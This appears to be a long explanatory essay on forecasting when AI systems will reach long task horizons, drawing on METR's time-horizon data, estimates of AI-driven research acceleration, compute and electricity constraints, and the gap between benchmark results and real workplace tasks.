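Moss fitted four trends to the TH1.1 data, each with ability growing over time in a different way. He treated METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. All four trends fitted about equally well. The table shows his average dates, with 95% intervals in brackets, for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. He mentions 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

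| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Superexponential, quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Superexponential, power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

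Moss's data ended before Opus 4.6 and Mythos, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the dates. His intervals are also too narrow, as he warns, because he treated the human completion times as exact. A statistician who works with METR commented that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest tasks, and that the times for the rest were noisy estimates.

A METR researcher replied that the more unusual shapes would fit badly if Moss included models back to GPT-2, and guessed that an exponential or slightly superexponential curve would fit best. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included and again found little difference in fit. All the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink in the older data. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data barely changed the range of dates he had initially assumed.

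Moss and METR's staff also disagreed about 80% horizons, by roughly a factor of ten for the newest model. This has a limited effect on the forecast, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 14 months at Moss's doubling time. His two ways of defining the 80% horizon gave dates 10 to 20 months apart, while the choice of shape moved the date for a 125-year horizon by up to three and a half years.

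A simple calculation shows why the shape of the trend matters so much. It again starts from 16 hours in March 2026, with a first doubling that takes 131 days. In its three versions, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Working month | Working year | 125 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | April 2027 | January 2028 | December 2028 |
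| the same time | June 2027 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| 10% more time | July 2027 | August 2029 | February 2036 |

The three paths reach tasks of one working month less than four months apart, which is well within METR's measurement error, but they reach 125 working years seven years apart. By the time the data could show which path AI is on, the fastest path would be most of the way to the target.

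Thomas Kwa of METR found the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Changing one growth parameter moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A reader of such a model should first find that parameter and check what evidence supports its value.

### The case for and against a superexponential

One serious argument for a superexponential curve is that going from one-year to two-year projects may take much less new skill than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. A person who can finish a one-year project can usually finish a two-year one. An AI system with enough general skill might then manage tasks of any length, and horizons would rise steeply as systems approached that level. The opposing view is that longer projects need abilities that short tests barely use, such as learning on the job, so each doubling could be harder than the last.

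The blogger titotal criticised how the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expressed the first argument mathematically. In one version of their model, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The durations then form a geometric series, so if the first doubling takes *d*, infinitely many doublings take only *d* ÷ 0.1 = 10*d* in total. With a first doubling of 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, in October 2029.

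The starting horizon doesn't appear in that formula. If AI could manage only one-minute tasks in March 2026, but the first doubling took the same 131 days, the curve would still reach infinity in the same month as before. As titotal argued, a forecast built this way depends mostly on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, and very little on what AI can do today.

titotal also objected that the curve didn't match past progress. The same check works on the example above. Run backwards from March 2026, the exponential reaches GPT-4's four-minute horizon in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release. The superexponential reaches it in July 2021, 20 months too early. A forecaster can repair the fit by shortening the current doubling time to about 84 days, but the horizon then becomes infinite in mid-2028. Anyone proposing a curve should be willing to show where it would have been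 in earlier years.

The *AI 2027* curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes that August, a commenter replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times that level within the year. The commenter was right, as Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of only about 42 minutes even on METR's later TH1.1 suite. Yet by May 2026 Mythos was at about three hours. The curve had been too high by a factor of almost six at the end of 2025, but horizons were growing so quickly that AI was only about half a year behind it.

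### Asking a chatbot to extend the line

There is reason to be careful with a chatbot's forecast from METR's values. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable language models, as measured by ECI score, made worse long-range forecasts on series that grow ever faster and might suddenly break.

This pattern first appeared in forecasts about a computer strategy game. The models read a report on the state of the game and forecast quantities such as a country's population or treasury, giving a range of values with probabilities. More capable models did better for the nearest dates, where the correlation between ECI and forecast quality was +0.67, but worse for the most distant dates, where it was −0.42.

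To find the cause, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which cases rose exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The models saw 60 steps of the rise and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. Stronger models tended to forecast worse (correlation −0.62). When growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash, they tended to forecast better (+0.61), so crashes alone didn't cause the problem. The stronger models recognized the exponential better and extended it more aggressively. They raised the top of their forecast range but not the bottom, and missed by a huge margin when the growth ended.

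The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2000s crash, and hyperinflation, but the researchers had chosen those cases because the trend broke. Their measles test avoided this selection bias by using every American season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data (1,339 series), and the correlation at 20 weeks was still −0.41. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such effect.

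Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't help with COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date fixed the problem for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crisis when asked. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave central forecasts about seven million times too high.

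Merrill and colleagues didn't test forecasts of AI progress, and today's best models are stronger than any in their study. But time horizons also grow fast and could break from their trend, so it is safer to do the extrapolation by hand and ask the chatbot for reasons the trend might end. A yes-or-no question may also work better than a range. In the strategy game, the more capable models gave better answers when asked whether a quantity would pass a stated threshold.

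### Rules of thumb

- Extend a trend no further than the length of the data behind it. The fast trend that began in 2024 supports forecasts to about the end of 2029. After that, the base rate and other evidence should count for more.
- Use at least three doubling times and more than one shape, and keep the whole range of dates.
- Choose the window before seeing which date it gives, and report the result for a longer window beside it.
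- Convert disagreements into doublings. If two people differ by a factor of two about today's horizon, they differ by only about four months on every later date.
- Write down the next value the trend predicts. From Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 80 hours by late December, and a 207-day doubling time gives 80 hours by the end of March 2027.

People who trust a trend too much often move their forecast by a year because of one new model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* recounts that after METR published its result for Mythos, a post on X suggested that AI was taking off. METR had warned that measurements at that level were noisy. Zvi, who expects fast progress himself, asked whether people should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. He also criticised those who treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline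 instead of one possibility. Another sign of trusting a trend too much is a forecast precise to the month for a target ten doublings away.

Too little trust in the trend is just as easy to recognise. Someone who dismisses the trend because all exponential growth eventually ends should say roughly when this growth will end and which measurement would prove them wrong. Someone who said the trend was levelling off at 4 hours, again at 12 and again at 40 should raise their probability of the next doubling. Anyone who gives no weight to rapid progress in 2027 needs a reason to expect the trend to break within months.

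## What could speed up or slow down the trend

Anyone who expects the trend to slow down or speed up needs a reason based on its causes. AI progress depends on computing power ("compute"), the money and electricity it requires, training data, researchers and better methods.

Compute grows because chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, which means about a third more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, a company that wants to triple its compute every year has to increase its spending 2.25-fold a year. Hypothetical spending of $20 billion a year would exceed $1.1 trillion a year after five years. If spending grew by only 25% a year, compute would grow 1.7-fold a year and double less than half as often. Investors' money hasn't run out yet. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive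 Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share offering.

A shortage of electricity could slow growth even if money doesn't run short, because new chips need power stations and grid connections. If supply started at 10 gigawatts and builders could add 10 more every year, it would grow by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and 33% in the third. A steady building rate would therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, even if construction never slowed.

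The number of human researchers grows far too slowly to explain much of a tenfold yearly rise in time horizons. Data could be a tighter limit, since people have written a limited amount of text. In programming and maths, companies get around this by giving models problems that a computer can mark and reinforcing whatever produced the right answers. Salvaggio credits this training, a form of reinforcement learning, with many of the past year's gains in those fields. The method is harder to use where a computer can't mark the answers.

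Reinforcement learning may also have given the trend a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. For example, if a company spends 5% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and its total training compute triples every year, it can increase the reinforcement learning compute tenfold a year for about two and a half years. By then reinforcement learning uses the whole budget and can only triple each year.

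According to Infobae, METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that methods, compute or data would seriously slow progress in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. The conclusion also covers only 12 months, which is a short period for a forecast about 2035.

### What a change in one cause does to the dates

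Suppose that time horizons double every four months, and that compute and methods each supply half of this progress. If *c* and *m* are their future growth rates as multiples of today's, then

New doubling time = 4 months ÷ (½*c* + ½*m*)

The last column shows when GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Compute growth | Progress in methods | Doubling time | Working year |
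|---|---|---|---|
| As now | As now | 4 months | July 2028 |
| Half | As now | 5.3 months | March 2029 |
| As now | Double | 2.7 months | December 2027 |
| Half | Double | 3.2 months | March 2028 |
| Half | Half | 8 months | June 2030 |

Halving compute growth would less than double the doubling time if methods kept improving at the old rate. But a compute shortage may slow that improvement too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute.

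Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model with this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They noted that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and derived that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth would then give the 8 months in the last row. When they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the model forecast that AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests.

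A seven-year delay would change most forecasts, but the estimate depends on assumptions that have become more doubtful. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, so a constant rate no longer describes the data well. The model also assumes there will be no runaway in which AI improves its own software without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues call their experimental evidence limited. Their result is a good reason to consider a long delay possible, but not to treat it as the most likely outcome.

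### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research feedback occurs when AI systems speed up AI development by doing part of the work. In its extreme form, often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI designs its own successors without people. The most detailed outside evidence on this feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds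 that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR's main measurement was a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, which means the company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After considering all its evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

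METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If the rate has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.2 times if the overall speed-up is 1.3 times, and 2.1 times if it is 3 times.

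People still run the research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A summer 2026 experiment described by Salvaggio suggests that AI agents could manage the engineering but still didn't recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. Researchers gave the agents the questions behind unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The newest models METR studied finished training between July and October, so they may do better than those agents.

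METR sees reasons why progress could be slower or faster than its index suggests. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and that progress may be slower on "messy" ones. Progress could also speed up further as AI automates more kinds of research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

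Outsiders can't settle these doubts from the redacted report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers shouldn't raise their estimates just because it exists.

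Another reason for caution is that a company about to sell shares has an interest in appearing to improve quickly. But Anthropic's earlier statements were, if anything, modest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly estimated AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

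### More compute and catching up

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Anthropic also uses compute to test ideas and to run the AI agents that write code and analyse results. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, argues that every leading company has enormously increased its spending on these other uses. On this view, Anthropic is using AI to improve AI, as ironmakers used iron tools to make more iron, but only as fast as it can pay to do so.

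Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, turns this into a calculation, using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

Speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy twice as much compute to test them. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, and AI's labour then accounts for only 55% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. If other causes explain a fifth of the acceleration, AI's labour accounts for 55% of the remaining four fifths, or 44% of the total. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half, and says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

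This assumes that Anthropic added research compute in roughly that proportion. It also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the purchase, and METR's 80% and a figure below 50% could both be right. For a forecast, the amount spent on compute matters more than whether AI caused the spending, because an acceleration that needs ever more research compute will fade if that spending slows.

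Catching up with competitors is another possible explanation, as Naam has argued. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Someone forecasting when any company will reach AGI should give the 1.4 at least as much weight as the 1.9.

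### Why workers report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report far larger speedups from AI than METR estimates for the company. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. The average reported gain for Mythos was fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express's coverage of METR's report.

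Exaggeration probably explains part of the difference. Todd points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and notes that the employees who use AI most were more likely to answer the Mythos poll. Greenblatt estimated the true gain from Mythos at about 1.6 instead of 4. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

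Even a perfectly accurate answer about one person's tasks would overstate the effect on the company's progress. An invented example shows how twelvefold could shrink:

1. An employee reports a twelvefold gain, but AI really makes the tasks it helps with four times as fast.
2. Those tasks used to take 70 of every 100 working hours. They now take 17.5, while meetings, decisions and waiting for results still take 30. The work is done in 47.5 hours, so the employee is 2.1 times as productive.
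3. Progress also needs research compute. If that hasn't changed, Greenblatt's formula gives 2.1^0.55, or a 1.5-fold speed-up.

The amount of code employees produce, like their opinions, is an uncertain measure of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Someone who spends half the week on other essential work can't use more than twice as much code unless the other work also speeds up or code can partly replace it. The eightfold rise could mean that the other work limits researchers less than it seems to, or equally that much of the new code is worth less. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and Kwa notes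 that others at METR disagree with him.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research without speeding it up any further after that. For AI alone to keep progress accelerating, each improvement in AI has to lead to another at least as large.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

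Suppose, for illustration, that making AI 1% better adds 0.8% to research effort, and that 1% more research effort makes AI 0.5% better. Each round of feedback is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the size of the last, so an initial 10% improvement leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, until the total approaches 16.7%. If 1% more effort instead made AI 1.5% better, the multiplier would be 1.2, and each round would be larger than the last.

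In a rough calculation published in September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the real loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seemed to be getting stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 1, the product is between 0.1 and 0.2, and an initial 10% gain would grow to 11% to 12.5%. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

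METR's doubling is compatible with both calculations, because it measures how much faster Anthropic now moves, not how much the next improvement will add. The elasticities could also change as AI takes over the parts of research that people still do. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

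Full automation still might not cause a runaway, since AI researchers would need compute for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. In Greenblatt's formula they partly replace each other, so 100 times as much labour with unchanged compute makes progress 12.6 times as fast. If research output were instead the harmonic mean of the two inputs, a simple formula for strong complements, the same increase would almost double the speed, and no amount of labour could more than double it. Small changes in labour have similar effects under both formulas. Today's modest speed-ups are therefore weak evidence about which formula would hold after full automation, and the disagreement about a runaway depends largely on that.

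### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers or governments could also deliberately slow AI down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. METR's assessment ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to show whether the call had any effect. A complete one-year halt would delay every later milestone by a year, and halving the rate of progress would double the remaining wait. A halt that covered only the largest training runs would delay progress by less than the length of the halt, because researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime. If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more reliably, and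 he favours regulation of that kind. A forecaster has to judge how likely governments are to impose a slowdown, how many companies and countries it would cover and how long it would last.

### Turning the causes into scenarios

The few scenarios below cover most of the difference that combinations of these causes could make. Each starts from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and a four-month doubling time. The changes in growth are assumptions for illustration.

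| Scenario | What happens | Doubling time | Working year | Doublings by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining feedback | AI takes over AI research, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 4 months, then ever shorter | March 2028 | Unlimited from January 2030 |
| Lasting boost | AI help doubles progress in methods, and compute grows as now | 2.7 months | December 2027 | 19 |
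| Present trend | Compute and methods keep growing as now | 4 months | July 2028 | 13 |
| Compute slowdown | Compute growth halves, and methods may slow with it | 5.3 to 8 months | March 2029 to June 2030 | 6 to 10 |
| Deliberate slowdown | Development stops for a year in 2027, then resumes at the old rate | 4 months after the halt | July 2029 | 10 |

With a lasting boost, the trend reaches a working year sooner than it does with self-sustaining feedback, which pulls ahead only in autumn 2028. Fast progress in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of self-sustaining feedback. In practice, chips and electricity would run short before the doublings became unlimited.

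*When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, says experts there disagreed about how likely increasingly automated AI research is, but it treats the possibility as a potential source of major strategic surprise. In the running example, the first two scenarios matter most for the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. A compute slowdown matters more for the 2035 estimate, and a one-year halt would make little difference to the 2050 one.

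Before weighting the scenarios, the forecaster has to make sure they don't overlap. The same future could include a boost from AI and then a compute shortage a few years later, so it helps to classify each future by whatever has most affected progress up to 2030. The causes also influence one another. Signs of self-sustaining feedback would attract more investment but also strengthen the case for stopping. Amodei called for a slowdown partly because AI was already helping to build its successors.

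## From test scores to real work

If METR's latest trend continues, an AI system will reach a 50% time horizon of one working month in about April 2027. It would then complete about half of a set of month-long technical tasks that have complete instructions and answers a computer can check, but few people's jobs consist of tasks like these.

Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are connected to other tasks and often involve other people. Goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. METR's original paper, which Witkin quotes, adds that few of its tasks penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. METR scored its tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors, and no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now far out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*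 (2025) also warned that it was unclear how longer horizons translate into real-world impact, since the same models couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

Some jobs may also not need a month-long horizon, because many people spend a month on dozens of separate short tasks. A system with a horizon of a few hours might do much of an office job if somebody gave it the right tasks in the right order.

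### Tasks that need judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested some of the judgement that AI research requires. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

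The evaluation-design result is hard to use in a forecast. A model whose designs were nearly useful would get the same zero as one whose designs were hopeless, so the result can't show how far models have to go or how fast they are improving. Scores for judging arguments can rise gradually, so that task is better for tracking progress.

OpenAI's researchers also see judgement as the part of their work that AI does worst. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they said people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. But a researcher who works on the first stage of training said that an AI agent had suggested important ideas. Another claimed to be better than AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but doubted this advantage would last long.

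### Records from inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for tasks the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, estimated how long a person would have needed, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

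In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the intervention figures, because OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks and allows human direction.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, gives success rates for agents working on their own.

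| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

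An AI judge may be too generous. The Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, has human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the test's makers tried AI judges instead, the scores were about two and a half times too high for one model and almost three times too high for another. OpenAI's tasks are different and its classifier may be better, but this is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of a high success rate from an AI judge.

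The best score given by human judges on the index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, so AI was improving quickly but still failing at most of this work.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the companies' data to argue that the trend charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes. He puts the figure at about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model.

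Naam compares these with the 80% time horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, which implies predictions of 8.8 and 6.2 hours.

If the gap stays constant, real work follows the same path as the benchmark but reaches each point later:

Delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is 5.0 doublings, or 18 months, and a 41-fold gap is 19 months. An error that looks enormous therefore moves the forecast by only about a year and a half. If horizons doubled every 207 days, the same 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

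Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. The delay then has no fixed size. For a target length *L*, it is

Delay = *r* × log₂(*L*/*R*) − *b* × log₂(*L*/*B*)

where *R* and *B* are today's horizons on real work and on the benchmark, and *r* and *b* are their doubling times. The table starts from 16 minutes and 8.8 hours in mid-October 2026 and assumes that the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling times for real work are illustrative.

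| 80% success at | Working month | Delay | Working year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | January 2028 | – | February 2029 | – |
| Real work, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2029 | 1.5 years | August 2030 | 1.5 years |
| Real work, doubling every 5 months | August 2030 | 2.6 years | February 2032 | 3.0 years |
| Real work, doubling every 7.2 months | May 2032 | 4.3 years | July 2034 | 5.4 years |

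Whether the gap is growing matters more than its present size. Doubling the gap from 33 to 66 would delay the forecast dates by less than four months if the gap then stayed constant. Halving the growth rate on real work would delay the date for a working month by almost three years and the date for a working year by almost four.

### How solid the gap is

The success rate depends on which tasks people choose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If researchers now hand over the harder four-hour tasks that they used to keep, the success rate will understate progress. It could also overstate progress, if researchers have learned which tasks agents fail at and stopped delegating them. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, but it would be another benchmark rather than a record of the work people actually delegate.

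Ambiguous and impossible requests can also make agents look worse, and they have a large effect on an 80% horizon. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a METR-style curve of typical steepness (*k* = 1), its measured 80% horizon would be a quarter of what it would be if every request were possible. If 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam has raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for faulty tools, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Removing every ambiguous request would go too far, because working out what a colleague meant is part of most jobs.

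The two sets of task times may not be comparable either. METR's contractors, who were new to each project, took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff on some tasks. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who already knows the code, this difference alone would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. But it wouldn't shorten the delay for an employer who wants AI to replace the person who knows the code.

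The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Naam's comparison covers four months, in which the benchmark trend predicts little more than one doubling, and Google has published data for only one period. A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages shows how uncertain the growth rate is. It uses the geometric midpoints of the two task-length ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's curve in two ways.

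| Fit | 50% horizon, March to October | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness can change | 51 min to 2 h 13 min | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| Same steepness in both months | 37 min to 2 h 30 min | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |

The first fit supports Naam, and its figure of 16 minutes happens to match his adjusted one. In the second fit, real work improves as fast as METR's benchmark and the gap doesn't grow, but it still reproduces all four percentages to within two percentage points. Both fits extend the curve from tasks that take several hours down to ones that take a few minutes, so success rates for short tasks would help decide between them.

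The two fits nearly agree at 50% success. GPT-6 Astra's benchmark horizon of roughly 40 hours is 16 to 18 times as long as its horizon on OpenAI's real work, which corresponds to a constant delay of 14 or 15 months. A delay of at least a year therefore seems likely for AI research. The delay may also keep growing, but this is unproven.

### Surges or a rising tide

AI might go from nearly useless to nearly perfect at a job within months, or it might improve gradually. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) calls the first pattern "crashing waves" and the second a "rising tide". METR's results had suggested surges, with models going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. The MIT researchers looked at thousands of real-world tasks and found that improvement was quick but smoother, and that surges were the exception.

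The steepness of METR's curve helps explain how both patterns can occur. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's March figures (*k* = 1), success at tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% over 6.3 doublings, or 23 months at 3.6 months each. On the flatter curve fitted to the October figures (*k* = 0.66), the same rise takes 9.6 doublings, or almost three years. Curves for messier work are probably flatter, because success depends on much besides task length.

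A rising tide gives people more warning, since AI would be doing a noticeable share of a job long before it could do nearly all of it. But it could mean a long wait for the last tasks, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. Success rates already differ widely within OpenAI. If its tasks were all about equally long, work at which agents succeed 25% of the time would be 13 to 19 months behind work at which they succeed 79% of the time. Both are technical work at a company that builds the agents, so other occupations could be further behind.

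### More code than software

An organisation may not produce much more even when AI does more of its tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, as people had predicted a year earlier. These teams release software only moderately faster, and it is still unclear whether their users are better off. Lower code quality and burnout may offset some of the gains.

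OpenAI similarly warned in September that its overall research progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures such as the amount of code its researchers write, because the hardest tasks to automate take up a growing share of their effort. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the only cause.

An earlier experiment showed that AI could do well on benchmarks and still make people slower. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that METR found early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%. In February 2026, METR published an update on how much AI helps developers, along with an exploratory estimate of time saved, based on coding-agent transcripts. By November, METR attributed most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI. The 19% slowdown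 is no longer a reasonable estimate for current tools, but it is a good reason to measure productivity directly.

Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every task someone can clearly specify, because the work between those tasks is hard to formalise. This is a better argument for a delay in AI's economic effects than in AGI as LEAP defines it. That definition requires AI to outperform professionals on only 90% of the useful tasks in each occupation, so much of the work Narayanan describes might fit into the remaining 10%.

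### When a 50% success rate is useful

One of Marcus's readers replied to his complaint about the 50% standard, arguing that a system that meets it is transformative for someone who reviews the output and throws away the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, an AI attempt costs almost nothing, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the AI fails. The expected time is then

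Time to check + chance of failure × 8 hours

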